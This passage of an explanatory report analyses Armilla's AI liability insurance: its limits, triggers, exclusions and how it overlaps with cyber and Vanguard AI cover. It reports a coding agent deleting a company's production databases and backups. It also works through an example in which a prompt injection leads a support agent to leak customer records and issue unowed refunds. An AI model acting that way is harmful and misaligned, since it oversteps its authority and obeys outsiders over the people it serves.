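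State regulators mainly supervise the sale. The broker must check that the insurer is eligible and collect a tax on the premium. In most states the broker must also look for a licensed insurer first. Usually three licensed insurers have to decline the risk, according to *What is Surplus Lines*, a guide from WSIA, the industry's trade association. A large company that qualifies as an "exempt commercial purchaser" can skip this step, according to Lloyd's *United States of America (USA)*. So a small business may need refusals from licensed insurers before it can buy Armilla's policy, while a Fortune 1000 bank may not.

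Those refusals should not be hard to get for a standalone AI policy, since the RAND study that Hinton described found no such policy in licensed insurers' filings. The NAIC says new kinds of insurance generally start in surplus lines because there is no loss history from which to calculate a price, and they may move to the licensed market once insurers have enough data. The absence of AI policies from the filings therefore does not mean that regulators had judged them unsafe.

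Surplus lines insurers also have more freedom over policy wording, which lets Armilla write a new kind of policy and change it quickly, as it did between April 2025 and January 2026. In *AI should inform underwriting decisions, not make them* (Sellers, 2026), Justin Camara, the new head of US business at CFC, an insurer that also sells AI cover, argues that AI and the limits of state regulation are pushing more risk into surplus lines. He also says brokers want clear answers about what AI cover includes.

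A buyer of surplus lines insurance mainly gives up the protection of the state guaranty fund, and every state requires the broker to disclose this. The loss matters less to a company buying a $25 million limit, because guaranty funds often cap payment at a few hundred thousand dollars per claim and many exclude large companies altogether. It matters more to a small business, although the NAIC notes that few surplus lines insurers have failed.

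### The aggregate and per-model limits

Armilla's January announcement (Armilla, 2026) did not mention a per-model limit. By November 2026, its product page listed a per-model limit of up to $5 million alongside the $25 million aggregate limit. It isn't clear whether the per-model limit already applied in January. In February, Armilla offered AI limits of "$25 million or more" in a package with Chaucer's cyber insurance (Armilla, 2026), so some buyers may be able to negotiate a higher total.

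The per-model limit matters a lot to a business with one important AI system. If a company buys the highest limits and its chatbot causes a covered loss of $12 million, the insurers pay $5 million and the company pays the other $7 million, even though $20 million of the aggregate limit remains. If five different models each cause a covered loss of $5 million in the same policy period, the insurers pay all $25 million apart from the deductibles.

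To work out the payment, apply the $5 million cap to each model's losses, add up the results, then apply the $25 million cap to the total. If L₁, L₂ and so on are the losses from each model in millions of dollars, the insurers pay:

min(25, min(5, L₁) + min(5, L₂) + …)

The table leaves out deductibles and treats the $5 million as a cap on each model's losses for the whole policy period.

| Covered losses in one policy period | Insurers pay | Business pays |
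|---|---:|---:|
| $12 million from one chatbot | $5 million | $7 million |
| $5 million from each of five models | $25 million | $0 |
| $5 million from each of six models | $25 million | $5 million |
| $12 million from one chatbot and $1 million from each of three other models | $8 million | $7 million |

A business can collect the full $25 million only if at least five of its models have serious losses. If it has only one model, its policy can pay at most $5 million, whatever the aggregate limit. This matters most for the smaller companies that Armilla was targeting in 2025, many of which may use a single chatbot. It also matters for a startup that sells one AI product to many clients, since a single fault could lead to claims from all of them.

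How much cover a buyer has then depends on what counts as one model, and Armilla has not published a definition. Suppose a retailer rents a single language model from a supplier and uses it in a customer chatbot, a hiring tool and an ordering agent. The three tools share one $5 million limit if "model" means the language model, but the retailer has up to $15 million if it means each tool. One of Armilla's example claims involves an agent that the policy lists individually, which may favor the second reading, but an example is weak evidence of what the contract says. A buyer would also want to know whether an updated chatbot counts as a new model, and whether the $5 million covers each claim or all claims about that model during the policy period.

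The way the policy counts claims also affects how the deductible applies. Suppose a chatbot gives the same wrong advice to 200 customers, each of whom loses $20,000, and the business has a $50,000 deductible per claim. The insurers pay $3.95 million of the $4 million total if the losses count as one claim, but nothing if they count as 200, because each loss is below the deductible. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, of the law firm Slaughter and May, say it is uncertain whether professional liability policies would treat repeated losses from a faulty AI system as one claim or many.

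### How defense costs reduce the limit

Legal fees appear to count toward the policy's limit, leaving less for settlements. In Armilla's example of a retailer whose chatbot promises false refunds, the policy covers the settlement and "agreed defense costs", both "within the limit". "Agreed" probably means that the insurers must approve the costs. Armilla warns that cover depends on the actual policy wording.

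In the earlier example of a chatbot that causes $12 million in damages, $1.5 million in legal fees would reduce the $5 million per-model limit to $3.5 million, and the company would pay the other $8.5 million of the damages itself. If the policy covered legal fees on top of the limit, the insurers would pay $6.5 million in total and the company would pay $7 million. If a longer case raised the legal fees to $3 million, only $2 million of the limit would remain for damages, and the company would pay $10 million.

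The same thing happens to the company with five failed models. If each case costs $1 million to defend as well as $5 million in damages, the insurers still pay $25 million, but $5 million of it goes to lawyers, so the company must pay the remaining $5 million in damages.

These costs can also set the insurers' interests against the customer's. When damages are likely to far exceed the limit, the insurers expect to pay $5 million whether the case settles early or goes to trial. Delay costs the customer money, because each month of legal work leaves less of the limit for a settlement. Even a successful defense reduces the limit. A shop that spends $2 million defeating a weak lawsuit in March could have only $3 million left for claims about the same chatbot until the policy period ends.

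## What the policy covers and what sets off payment

Armilla's policy pays what a business owes to others after its AI fails, and Armilla sorts those failures into six kinds. The public descriptions of the policy come from press releases and web pages, and according to a disclaimer on Armilla's website, they do not "amend, modify, or supplement" the contract. They give a fair idea of who must suffer harm and which costs the insurers cover, but they are much less clear about how badly an AI system must perform before the insurers owe anything.

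### The six kinds of loss

Model error means a wrong answer or prediction that costs someone else money. It includes hallucinations, which are false statements an AI system presents as fact. Armilla AI gives the example of a lender whose loan model misclassifies applicants after its input data shifts. A partner bank then makes a claim against the lender for its losses from the approvals. The insurers would pay the bank's damages or a settlement, plus the lender's legal costs, but not the lender's losses on loans it kept.

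Model output cover applies when the AI's output itself causes harm. Suppose a consulting firm's AI research assistant puts one client's unreleased pricing plan into a report for a competitor. The client sues for breach of confidentiality, and the policy pays for the firm's defense and any damages. The January 2026 release also mentioned "harmful or misleading outputs", a phrase broad enough to include bad legal advice. The current product page gives only defamation, breach of confidentiality and disclosure of trade secrets as examples.

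An agent can cause a loss by acting wrongly or by failing to ask for help. Suppose a payroll company's agent retries a client's failed tax payment for a week without alerting a person. The tax authority charges the client $90,000 in penalties, and the client demands the money from the payroll company. In January, Armilla listed such "escalation errors" along with incorrect decisions and improper use of tools (the software an agent uses to do its work).

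Private information can also leak without a hacker. An employer's chatbot might answer a question about holiday rules by mentioning a colleague's medical leave. The colleague could sue, and a privacy regulator could investigate. Armilla's policy covers both the claim and the investigation, but the descriptions of this coverage don't mention privacy fines.

Property damage cover is for other people's property. If a landlord's AI heating controller shuts down in a freeze and a pipe bursts, the policy could pay for the ruined stock of the shop downstairs. The landlord would have to pay for the pipe or claim on ordinary property insurance.

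Regulatory cover applies even without an injured customer. If a state attorney general investigates whether an employer's AI hiring tool discriminates, the policy would pay for lawyers and any fine that the law lets an insurer pay, even if no rejected applicant sues.

### What January 2026 added

Insurance Journal reported that the April 2025 policy covered hallucinations, other departures from expected behavior, and drift, which is the decline in a model's performance as real data diverge from its training data. National Law Review (2025) gave almost the same list. Neither account mentioned property damage, AI regulations or leaks of private data, all of which Armilla included in the January expansion.

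Property damage and defamation are the parts of the list that fit Armilla's statement that the policy now includes "traditional General Liability coverages".

Some of the additions may have changed coverage less than the release suggests. The first policy already covered legal liability when AI departed from expected behavior, so it might have paid a defamation claim over a hallucinated accusation. If so, naming defamation made the coverage clearer but added little protection. Only a comparison of the two contracts could show which losses were newly covered in January.

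### "All-risks" and "underperforming"

Armilla's head of distribution, Phil Dawson, still called the policy "all-risks" in May 2026. *Covering AI* (Dawson, 2026) recommends the policy to AI vendors whose customers demand proof of insurance.

Even a policy that covers everything it doesn't exclude has to state what kind of event it insures. An all-risks policy on a factory covers damage from almost any cause, but it pays only if the factory is damaged. Armilla's policy could likewise cover underperformance from any cause but require the customer to show that the AI underperformed.

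Armilla's descriptions are inconsistent about this requirement. Its web page *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance* describes the six kinds of loss more fully than the January release does, and mentions underperformance in five of them. The release mentioned it in only one, as one of several causes.

| Kind of loss | Underperformance in the January 2026 release? | On the November 2026 product page? | On the fuller web page? |
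|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | Yes, as one possible cause | No | Yes |
| Model output | No | No | Yes |
| Agent failure | No | No, but one example uses a performance measure | Yes |
| Privacy loss without a breach | No | No | No |
| Property damage | No | Yes | Yes |
| Regulatory violation | No | Yes | Yes |

"Underperformance" is also ambiguous. On the fuller page, Armilla gives "errors, inaccurate outputs, hallucinations" as examples. If any error counts, one hallucination could be enough for a claim, but the policy is much narrower if underperformance means falling below an agreed standard. Armilla's launch announcement was ambiguous in the same way, because it based the trigger on underperformance and then gave critical errors and hallucinations as examples.

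The clearest independent account, a May 2025 Financial Times article that Armilla AI reposted, supports the narrower reading. It reported that the policy would pay only if the insurer judged that the AI had performed below initial expectations, so a mistake alone would not be enough. Armilla's example was a chatbot that went from giving correct information 95 percent of the time to 85 percent. Karthik Ramakrishnan, Armilla's chief executive, said the company assesses how likely a model is to degrade and then compensates "if the models degrade".

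That article describes the first version of the policy, and some later statements suggest a broader trigger. When Armilla and Chaucer announced a package with cyber insurance in February 2026, they listed "erroneous outputs" separately from "model underperformance". There would be little reason to list both if the policy treated an erroneous output only as evidence of underperformance. Still, press releases are often repetitive, and this one was not written to define the trigger.

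*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and finds that Armilla publicly claims its liability policy covers 30 of the threats. The paper generally counts a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing names it, and warns that actual contracts would support fewer claims of cover. The result shows how much cover Armilla advertises, but not when the insurers would pay, because a named threat could still have to pass a performance test first.

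### The procurement agent, with numbers

The product page shows that performance standards still matter for at least some customers. In its third example, a procurement firm's policy lists an AI agent with a "Model Metric" (Armilla's term for a performance measure written into the policy) for order accuracy. The agent falls below the metric and places orders with the wrong suppliers. The firm's clients claim their extra costs, and the policy covers the claims.

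Armilla gives no figures, so suppose the metric is 98 percent accuracy. The agent places 10,000 orders in three months, and the firm finds that 93 percent were correct. That means 700 orders were wrong, compared with 200 at 98 percent. If each mistake costs a client $400, the clients' claims come to $280,000. With a single $50,000 deductible, the insurers pay $230,000.

The insurers might argue for a smaller payment. A 98 percent metric allows 200 wrong orders, so they could treat those as a normal cost of running the agent and pay only for the other 500. The covered loss would then be $200,000, and they would pay $150,000 after the deductible. Armilla's example favors the higher payment because it doesn't subtract the errors allowed under the metric.

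Whether the insurers pay can depend on the period over which accuracy is measured. Suppose another agent places 5,000 orders a month and gets 99.5 percent of them right in January and February, but 95.5 percent in March. A policy that measures accuracy monthly would record a failure in March, when the agent got 225 orders wrong. Over the whole quarter, the agent made 275 mistakes in 15,000 orders, an accuracy of about 98.2 percent, so a policy that measures accuracy quarterly would record no failure.

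The number of orders checked matters too. If the firm samples only 100 orders, an agent whose true accuracy is exactly 98 percent will score below that about a third of the time by chance, but it will score 93 percent or lower less than once in 200 samples. A score of 93 percent or lower is good evidence of a real problem, while a score of 97 percent shows very little. A well-written Model Metric would have to specify the sample as well as the percentage.

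It would also have to specify who keeps the records. *AI Insurance, AI Assurance and Risk Mitigation* (Buckley, 2026) describes a panel discussion with Dawson and three other specialists. The panel concluded that insurance that pays when a system misses a performance target needs tamper-proof data. Armilla's policy pays only if an outsider also makes a claim, which makes it harder to profit from a false report. But the procurement firm would probably control the order logs, and once its clients had sued, it would gain from showing that accuracy had fallen below 98 percent.

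### One ruinous error

Suppose the agent gets 4,950 of 5,000 orders right in a month, an accuracy of 99 percent. One of its 50 mistakes is a $3 million order for steel that the client didn't want and the supplier won't take back. The client sues the procurement firm for $3 million.

If the policy pays only when the agent falls below its 98 percent metric, the insurers owe nothing for a large loss that occurs while the agent still meets it. They would pay for a month of small mistakes at 97 percent accuracy, but the firm could probably absorb a series of $400 losses and needs insurance most for the large one.

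The problem comes from counting every mistake equally. The firm could ask Armilla to measure accuracy by the value of orders instead. If all the other orders were worth $2,000 each, the agent would have placed only about 76 percent of the total value correctly, well below the metric. That would work for the steel order, but not for harms that have no price when they occur.

Defamation is one such harm, since a chatbot could give a million accurate answers and falsely accuse one person of fraud without any visible change in its accuracy. A single leaked medical record could go unnoticed in the same way. If payment depended on average performance, much of the output and privacy cover would be nearly useless, so the policy may well treat those claims differently. Armilla's description of the privacy cover supports this, because it is the only one of the six descriptions that doesn't mention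 underperformance in any of the three versions compared above.

The retailer's chatbot, which quotes a refund policy that doesn't exist, falls between these cases. Armilla's example has no Model Metric, and the insurance still covers the settlement. But the chatbot "starts quoting" the false policy, which suggests a repeated failure and a change from earlier behavior. Armilla told the Financial Times that its insurance would have covered the loss in the Air Canada case, where a chatbot invented a discount, if the chatbot had performed worse than expected. A single bad answer to a passenger might not meet that condition.

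Before it launched the policy, Armilla explained in *AI Errors Just Cost You $1M. Are You Covered?* (2025) that a model "may perform as intended and still experience performance failures", because it works with probabilities and will sometimes be wrong. The article presents this as a weakness of older insurance, but Armilla's policy would have the same weakness if the insurers paid only after a decline in average performance.

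An insurer can instead base the trigger on individual events. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that Cowbell's new policy for businesses that use AI agents covers an "AI Incident", which includes an AI tool producing inaccurate output, acting without required approval or going beyond its authorized role. The steel order could qualify without any calculation of average accuracy, subject to Cowbell's exclusions.

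Armilla's policy probably uses Model Metrics for at least some listed systems, but the published evidence doesn't show that it requires one for every kind of loss. A buyer could ask Armilla to confirm in writing whether it would pay for the steel order. If not, "all-risks" would be a misleading description of that agent's cover.

### The older warranty's terms

The nearest public document to the policy wording is *AI Software Performance Warranty*, a sample of terms for Armilla's performance warranty that the insurance firm One80 Intermediaries issued in June 2024. Under these terms, Armilla promises the model's buyer that the vendor's service will meet the performance and fairness metrics in its assessment. The warranty lasts one year, has no deductible and pays at most the annual cost of the model.

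Suppose a law firm pays $120,000 a year for a model that reviews contracts. Armilla assesses the model's accuracy at 95 percent, but it later drops to 85 percent. Before making a claim, the firm must notify the vendor and allow time for a repair. If the repair fails, the firm can claim up to $120,000, even if the clauses the model missed have cost the firm $2 million.

The firm can claim without first being sued. Under typical errors and omissions insurance, by contrast, a customer would have to sue the technology provider to reach the insurance money, said Michael Giuliano of the risk advisory firm McGill and Partners in *Chatbots Can Go Awry. Is There an Insurance Hedge for That?* (Weldon, 2025).

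The exclusions would leave many realistic failures uncovered. The warranty does not cover a model that the vendor has modified in a way that changes its performance, so the law firm could lose its protection after a bad update. It also excludes the use of data that are missing, inaccurate, incomplete or misleading compared with the data Armilla tested. If the firm gave the model blurred scans after Armilla had tested it on clean documents, Armilla could refuse the claim.

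The sample terms also exclude failures caused by cyberattacks, adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model go wrong), or any incident that the customer's cyber insurance covers. They also exclude cases where the system hosting the model is unavailable, or where the customer uses the model for something the vendor's terms or Armilla's report ruled out.

Another clause limits the warranty to the "effectiveness and accuracy" of Armilla's verification service, which is hard to reconcile with the main promise. If a model failed in June, Armilla could argue that it owes nothing because its test was accurate in January. The customer would reply that the warranty covers results from the vendor's service, and the sample terms include no way to reconcile the two readings.

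Armilla has since changed the product and now markets the warranty to AI vendors, which can use it to guarantee accuracy or a business result in their contracts with customers. For MKIII, which makes loan-decision software, Armilla issued a warranty that compensates for verified losses if the model's accuracy falls below set thresholds. This compensation could be worth much more than a refund of the annual fee.

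The warranty's exclusions may not apply to the liability policy, and Armilla's lending example suggests that at least one doesn't. In that example, the liability policy pays after the model's input data shifts, a claim that an insurer could refuse under a broad reading of the warranty's data exclusion. The exclusion for modified models would also be a problem for a business that rents a language model, since the supplier may update it without asking. Buyers should check the liability policy for similar terms, particularly if their AI changes often.

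Armilla and Chaucer's February 2026 package is a closer parallel to the cyberattack exclusion, because its AI policy covers losses "where no cyber event has occurred". But the package was a special arrangement between two policies, so it doesn't establish what the standalone policy excludes.

### When an insurer can pay a fine

In its January release, Armilla promised to cover "insurable fines" from investigations under laws such as the EU AI Act and the Colorado AI Act. Its current web pages refer only to "fines", but the change in wording does not make any more fines insurable.

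The law restricts insurance for fines because a fine is supposed to punish. If an insurer pays it, the company that broke the rules may have little reason to behave better. Damages instead compensate a victim, who benefits if the company has an insurer to pay them.

Legal systems balance these aims differently. Some mainly restrict insurance for deliberate or criminal conduct, while others restrict cover for fines more broadly. US states have long differed on whether punitive damages, which raise the same concern, can be insured. Whether a policy can cover a payment can therefore depend on how the company broke the law, whether the payment punishes or compensates, and which state's or country's law governs the policy. Some liability policies try to apply whichever relevant law is most favorable to cover. Armilla's public descriptions don't mention such a term.

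Whether a fine is insurable can make a large difference to a customer's payout. Suppose an employer spends $400,000 defending its hiring tool and is then fined $1 million. With a $50,000 deductible, the policy pays $1.35 million if the fine is insurable and $350,000 if it is not.

The current wording may also cover fewer investigations. It covers those "into AI underperformance", whereas the January release referred to investigations under AI regulations. For example, an employer could break a rule by failing to tell applicants that it uses AI, even if the hiring tool works as intended. The January description seems to cover an investigation into that failure, but the current one may not.

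The laws have also been changing. Colorado passed its AI Act in 2024 and in 2025 postponed its start to June 2026. In May 2026 Dawson still listed Colorado among the states where AI legislation was advancing. The EU act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties begin in stages. The panel that Buckley describes noted in February 2026 that many of the technical standards behind the act were still under development, so it was unclear what compliance would require. A buyer needs to check which duties apply during its policy period, and whether the policy would cover a law that amends or replaces one it names.

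### What the public descriptions leave open

Copyright and discrimination are the most surprising omissions from Armilla's six descriptions, because customers are asking for both. Dawson quotes a Fortune 100 company's contract that requires AI vendors to insure against algorithmic bias, hallucinations, copyright infringement and regulatory penalties. One of Armilla's recent clients, a video generation platform with about $200 million in revenue, had to show it had copyright and bias cover. The policy might still cover such claims, since a bias claim might count as a model error and a copyright claim might arise from a model's output.

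Dawson says the company's insurance lets vendors produce the certificate their customers require. The certificate shows that a policy exists, but a vendor would still need to check that the policy covers copyright lawsuits. The coverage limit may also be too low. Dawson reports that customers often want more than $10 million per claim, and Armilla's standard offer stops at $5 million per model. A vendor whose ordinary professional liability policy has no copyright exclusion may already have some protection. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, a Massachusetts federal court ruled in February 2026 that an insurer had to defend copyright claims under such a policy.

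Whether the policy covers bodily injury is less clear. Armilla's statement about general liability coverages suggests that it does, but its list names property damage and not bodily injury. Suppose an AI-controlled forklift destroys a visitor's laptop and breaks the visitor's leg. The policy might pay for the laptop and leave the much larger injury claim to the company's general liability insurer, which may have added an AI exclusion. In *AI Risks Becoming More Evident* (2025), Armilla's repost of a Law.com article, Michael Levine, an insurance lawyer at Hunton Andrews Kurth, advises companies to look first to their older policies even if they have AI insurance. His advice is especially useful for injury claims.

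The pages also don't explain how the policy treats intentional acts. General liability insurance normally covers injury or damage that the insured "neither expected nor intended", as Law360's *How CGL Policies May Respond To Novel AI Psychosis Claims* puts it. A company that deliberately programs a chatbot to lie shouldn't expect any liability insurer to pay. Coverage is less clear for a company that knows its AI is failing and keeps using it. If the procurement firm sees on 1 March that its agent's accuracy has dropped to 93 percent but leaves it running until May, the insurers could argue that the firm expected the later losses. They could use the same metric that helps the firm prove underperformance to show when it learned of the problem.

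Promises in contracts create a similar uncertainty. Armilla warns that technology errors and omissions policies typically exclude liability a company takes on by promising, in an AI indemnity clause, to cover a customer's losses. It doesn't say whether its own policy covers such promises. The procurement firm might owe its clients a fixed penalty whenever accuracy falls below 98 percent, even if the clients lose nothing. The insurers could accept the clients' claims for extra costs but refuse to pay the penalty.

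A requirement to list AI systems could exclude tools that management doesn't know about. Leung and colleagues found no product whose public materials expressly covered "shadow AI", meaning employees' use of AI without their employer's approval. If Armilla covers only listed systems, a report that an employee drafts with a private chatbot account would fall outside the policy. None of Armilla's pages states that every system must be listed, so this also depends on the contract.

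Whether the policy pays could depend as much on timing as on wording. Some liability policies cover claims made during the policy period, while others cover harm that happens during it. A bad loan decision may take two years to lead to a lawsuit, and by then the lender may have switched insurers. Armilla doesn't publish which type its policy is or whether it covers mistakes made before the policy began.

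The clearest gap is the insured's own losses, since Armilla AI describes the policy as responding to claims from third parties. A speaker at the panel Buckley describes raised the case of Zillow, a property company that lost about $300 million of its own money when its house-pricing algorithm met conditions outside its training data. Bacudo reports that Cowbell's policy, by contrast, covers some of a business's own losses.

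## Which policy pays when a loss involves cyber, technology and AI

A business that buys Armilla's policy usually has other insurance too. Because each policy covers particular causes of loss, one AI failure can fall under several policies or none.

### How AI's role in a loss affects the claim

Leung and colleagues point out that AI can be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used, the product that failed or just part of the background. If a thief clones a manager's voice to order a payment, AI is the tool, and the victim would probably claim on its crime policy, which covers theft and fraud. If a lawyer files a brief citing cases a chatbot invented, the client's claim looks like ordinary professional negligence.

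The insurer Allianz handled a case in which an outage hit the platform that ran a large retailer's supply chain. The retailer used AI for forecasting, inventory and warehouse work. Distribution centers had to switch to paper, and workers picked the wrong products. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's center for AI claims, thinks reliance on AI contributed more to the loss than the outage did, as Hinton reports in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (2026).

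Insurers often record such losses as cyber, D&O or product liability claims. Businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in Allianz's annual survey, but AI isn't in the top 20 in Allianz's claims data. Daum may be right that the confirmed AI losses are "just the tip of the iceberg", but nobody has counted the hidden losses.

Other losses may fit no policy. In April 2026 a coding agent at the software company PocketOS deleted the company's production databases and their backups in nine seconds. Nobody had broken in. The agent used a valid credential with too many permissions. Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, warns that cyber policies are written with an intruder in mind, so such an event might not trigger them. Armilla's liability policy wouldn't pay to rebuild the databases either, though it might pay if customers sued over their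 lost records.

Tech E&O insurance has a different weakness. In a report summarized by Carrier Management (2026), Armilla and the reinsurance broker Lockton Re write that insurers designed it for software that fails in fairly predictable ways, such as bugs, outages and configuration mistakes. Some insurers have added cover for hallucinations and wrong decisions by algorithms, but Armilla and Lockton Re warn that these additions may be too narrow and mainly help companies that develop AI. They also note that many employment practices policies, which cover claims such as discrimination in hiring, refer to "natural persons". An insurer could argue that this wording excludes a decision by a hiring model.

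The law firm Ropes & Gray says two insurers selling the same type of policy can cover AI losses differently. Thomas Bentz, an insurance lawyer at Holland & Knight, asks in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* whether bodily injury caused by an AI program belongs under general liability or cyber insurance.

### Four scenarios from AXA XL and S-RM

In a report published on 23 September 2026, the insurer AXA XL (2026) and the security consultancy S-RM described four AI losses that would involve different policies. Hinton's *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (2026) notes that they did not state which policy would pay for each. Chubb's guide for insurance buyers matches similar incidents to policies, but warns that the result depends on the policy wording. The table combines the report's losses with the guide's matches.

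| AXA XL and S-RM's scenario | Policy most likely to respond, based on Chubb's guide | Possible dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud using a deepfake | Crime | Whether a fake voice or video counts as an "instruction" |
| AI-related data breach | Cyber | Whether the policy covers the way the data got out |
| Defective output that causes a loss to someone else | Tech E&O or other professional liability | Whether the person relied on the output and lost money as a result |
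| Outage at a critical AI provider | Cyber, if it covers technology outages | Whether the cover extends to a supplier's failure |

Of the four scenarios, Armilla's policy best fits the defective output. It could also cover some data leaks. The fraud and the outage mainly cost the business its own money, so a company that bought only Armilla's policy would have little protection against them.

In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum of CyberCube, which sells risk analysis to insurers, also let the answer vary by insurer. They set out a grid of six families of AI events against eleven types of policy, which each insurer fills in from its own policy wording. They doubt that any single policy, including a standalone AI policy, can cover all the ways AI will change insurance.

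### How Vanguard AI divides a loss

Chaucer and Armilla launched Vanguard AI on 10 February 2026, a package meant to reduce disputes over which policy covers an AI loss. It combines Chaucer's cyber and tech E&O insurance with Armilla's AI liability policy, and offers $10 million in cyber limits and at least $25 million for AI liability. Chaucer already sold a cyber policy under the Vanguard name, with a cyber liability limit of up to $15 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2025).

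According to Chaucer's release, its policy covers data breaches, ransomware, system outages, business interruption and liability for technology services. Armilla's policy covers losses caused by an AI model's behavior "where no cyber event has occurred". A retailer would claim under Chaucer's policy if a ransomware gang locked its systems, and under Armilla's if its chatbot misstated the refund policy though no one had tampered with it.

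The limits are separate, so a large chatbot claim doesn't use up the money available for a ransomware claim. The separation also protects Chaucer. Piers Tuggey, its head of cyber, said in Armilla's version of the announcement that AI exposure could "distort coverage lines it was never priced for". Chaucer chose to work with Armilla instead of extending its cyber policy to cover AI.

The companies have agreed in advance on rules for incidents that combine a cyber event, a technology failure and AI behavior. Both releases say the rules allow claims to be "allocated by harm". This probably means that the insurers divide the costs by type of damage, so that one policy might pay for leaked data and the other for a bad financial decision. But *Chaucer and Armilla AI introduce Vanguard AI* (Mixides, 2026) says the rules divide claims by the "source of harm", which could mean that the insurers look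 at what started the incident. The companies' wording deserves more weight, but they have not published the rules.

Taken literally, the phrase "where no cyber event has occurred" would prevent Armilla's policy from paying anything once a hacker was involved, even for a mistake the AI made on its own. The rules presumably override that condition in mixed cases.

Chaucer has a financial interest in which policy pays, because it also helps insure Armilla's policy. If Chaucer bore all of the risk on the cyber policy and half on the AI policy, moving $1 million of a claim from the cyber policy to the AI policy would save it $500,000 and cost the AI policy's other insurers the same amount. Clear rules set before a loss would make it harder for either side to argue for the result that costs it less.

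### Example: a manipulated support agent

Suppose a company sells tickets online for theaters and uses an AI support agent to answer buyers' questions. An outsider types instructions into the public chat window that look like orders from the company's staff, a kind of manipulation called prompt injection. The agent follows the instructions, disclosing 20,000 ticket buyers' records and granting refunds to people who aren't owed any.

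The incident costs $2.5 million. The company spends $500,000 investigating the leak and notifying ticket buyers, and $1.5 million defending and settling their privacy claims. The other $500,000 is the refunds the agent paid, $300,000 from the theaters' money, which the theaters demand back, and $200,000 from the company's own account.

First, suppose the company has separate cyber, tech E&O and AI liability policies from insurers that have agreed on nothing in advance. Each policy has a $50,000 deductible.

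The cyber insurer refuses to pay for the leak because nobody broke into the system. The outsider used a public chat window, and the agent had permission to open the records. Leung and colleagues use almost the same case to illustrate unclear cover, since an insurer might not accept prompt injection as "unauthorized access to a Computer System". Laux and colleagues add that AI blurs the distinction between malicious and accidental acts, which cyber policies often rely on.

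The tech E&O insurer blames an attack for the theaters' losses and sends the company back to the cyber insurer. The AI insurer does the same. Each argument is plausible alone, but together they leave the company paying the whole $2.5 million, at least at first.

The company might then sue and win. If the cyber insurer pays for the leak and the tech E&O insurer pays the theaters, they owe $1.95 million and $250,000, respectively, after deductibles. The company still bears $300,000, including the $200,000 in refunds from its own account, plus any lawsuit costs it can't recover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) calls losses like the refunds "first-party losses", and liability insurance doesn't cover them. A crime policy might, but Chubb warns that many crime policies exclude pure error, so the company would have to show that the refunds resulted from fraud.

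In its January release, Armilla said its policy "responds ahead of traditional policies". That promise would help if all three insurers agreed they covered the loss and argued only over who should pay first, but it wouldn't settle whether the manipulation was a cyberattack.

In Gallagher's survey, 44 percent of respondents who knew of AI losses said insurance had only partially covered them, but the figures don't show how often a dispute between insurers was the reason.

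Now suppose the company has Vanguard AI, with a $50,000 deductible on each of its two policies. The table shows three ways the rules might treat the same incident. All three are guesses about unpublished terms, and they assume that Chaucer's policy covers the costs of investigating the leak and notifying buyers.

| How the rules might work | Chaucer's policy pays | Armilla's policy pays | The company pays |
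|---|---:|---:|---:|
| By harm: leaked data to Chaucer, the theaters' refunds to Armilla | $1.95 million | $250,000 | $300,000 |
| By source, treating the outsider as the source | $2.25 million | $0 | $250,000 |
| By source, treating the AI's behavior as the source | $0 | $1.75 million | $750,000 |

Dividing the claim by harm gives the company the same $2.2 million it would have won in court. The rules save it a lawsuit and perhaps years of waiting, but they don't add cover. The company does much worse if the insurers treat the AI's behavior as the cause of the whole loss. Armilla's policy would pay the ticket buyers and the theaters, but probably not the $500,000 for investigation and notification, because the company owes that money to its own contractors, not to people its AI harmed.

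The allocation would matter more in a larger leak. Suppose the ticket buyers' claims cost $14 million instead of $1.5 million. If the rules allocate all the leak costs to Chaucer's policy, it pays its $10 million limit and leaves $4.5 million unpaid. The company might be unable to use its $25 million of AI cover for the leak. Neither release explains whether Armilla's policy would pay once Chaucer's limit ran out.

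### Proving what happened

Even with good rules, insurers need evidence of what caused a loss. The ticket company's ordinary computer logs might show that the agent opened 20,000 records, but not what the outsider typed or why the agent obeyed. Without the conversation, the insurers couldn't easily tell whether the outsider had manipulated the agent or the agent had made a mistake by itself. Joani Green of S-RM said that "traditional logs may not be enough" to explain an AI incident, according to Hinton. The S-RM and AXA XL report found that investigators are less confident in their conclusions when a company keeps no record of prompts, responses and the agent's tool use.

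Such records could also hurt the company if they show that staff ignored earlier warnings about the agent, which would strengthen the ticket buyers' case. But a company that deletes its records could struggle to prove its insurance claim.

On its page for vendors, Armilla encourages AI vendors to ask whether a policy defines how "caused by AI" is decided or whether "my insurer get[s] to decide that at claim time". Buyers of Vanguard AI should ask the same question, and also how the policies define a cyber event. Neither Chaucer nor Armilla has publicly reported a claim under the package, so there is no evidence yet that its rules make payment faster.

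### Insurers outside the package

Vanguard AI's allocation rules can settle only disputes between Chaucer's policy and Armilla's. Suppose the ticket company's shareholders sue its directors for failing to supervise the support agent. If the company's D&O insurer has added a broad AI exclusion, it can refuse the claim, and the allocation rules don't bind that insurer.

The same problem arises if the company keeps a cyber policy from another insurer and buys only Armilla's AI policy. The cyber insurer might explicitly cover AI but cap the payment. Salangsang gives the example of $5 million in cyber insurance that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim. Under that cap, the ticket company would recover at most a quarter of its $2 million in leak costs.

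This objection limits the package, but Vanguard AI is still useful because it includes both cyber and tech E&O cover. Chubb's guide names cyber as the likely first policy for a manipulated chatbot and tech E&O as the common overlap. The customer still has to check its general liability, D&O, crime and employment policies separately.

Chubb advises buyers to have their broker work through at least three AI incidents across all their policies before renewal. If they find a gap, Fenwick suggests negotiating custom wording or considering a "difference-in-conditions" policy, which can pay for some losses that the underlying policies don't cover. The ticket company could use the manipulation of its support agent as one of these incidents and ask each insurer to say in writing whether its policy would cover the loss.

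## How the risk is assessed and priced without a claims history

Insurers usually set prices from past claims. A car insurer knows how often drivers of a certain age crash and what the repairs cost. Armilla has sold its liability policy only since April 2025, so it needs another way to estimate how often a customer's AI will lead to a claim and how much each claim will cost. It has published no claims figures.

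### The basic calculation

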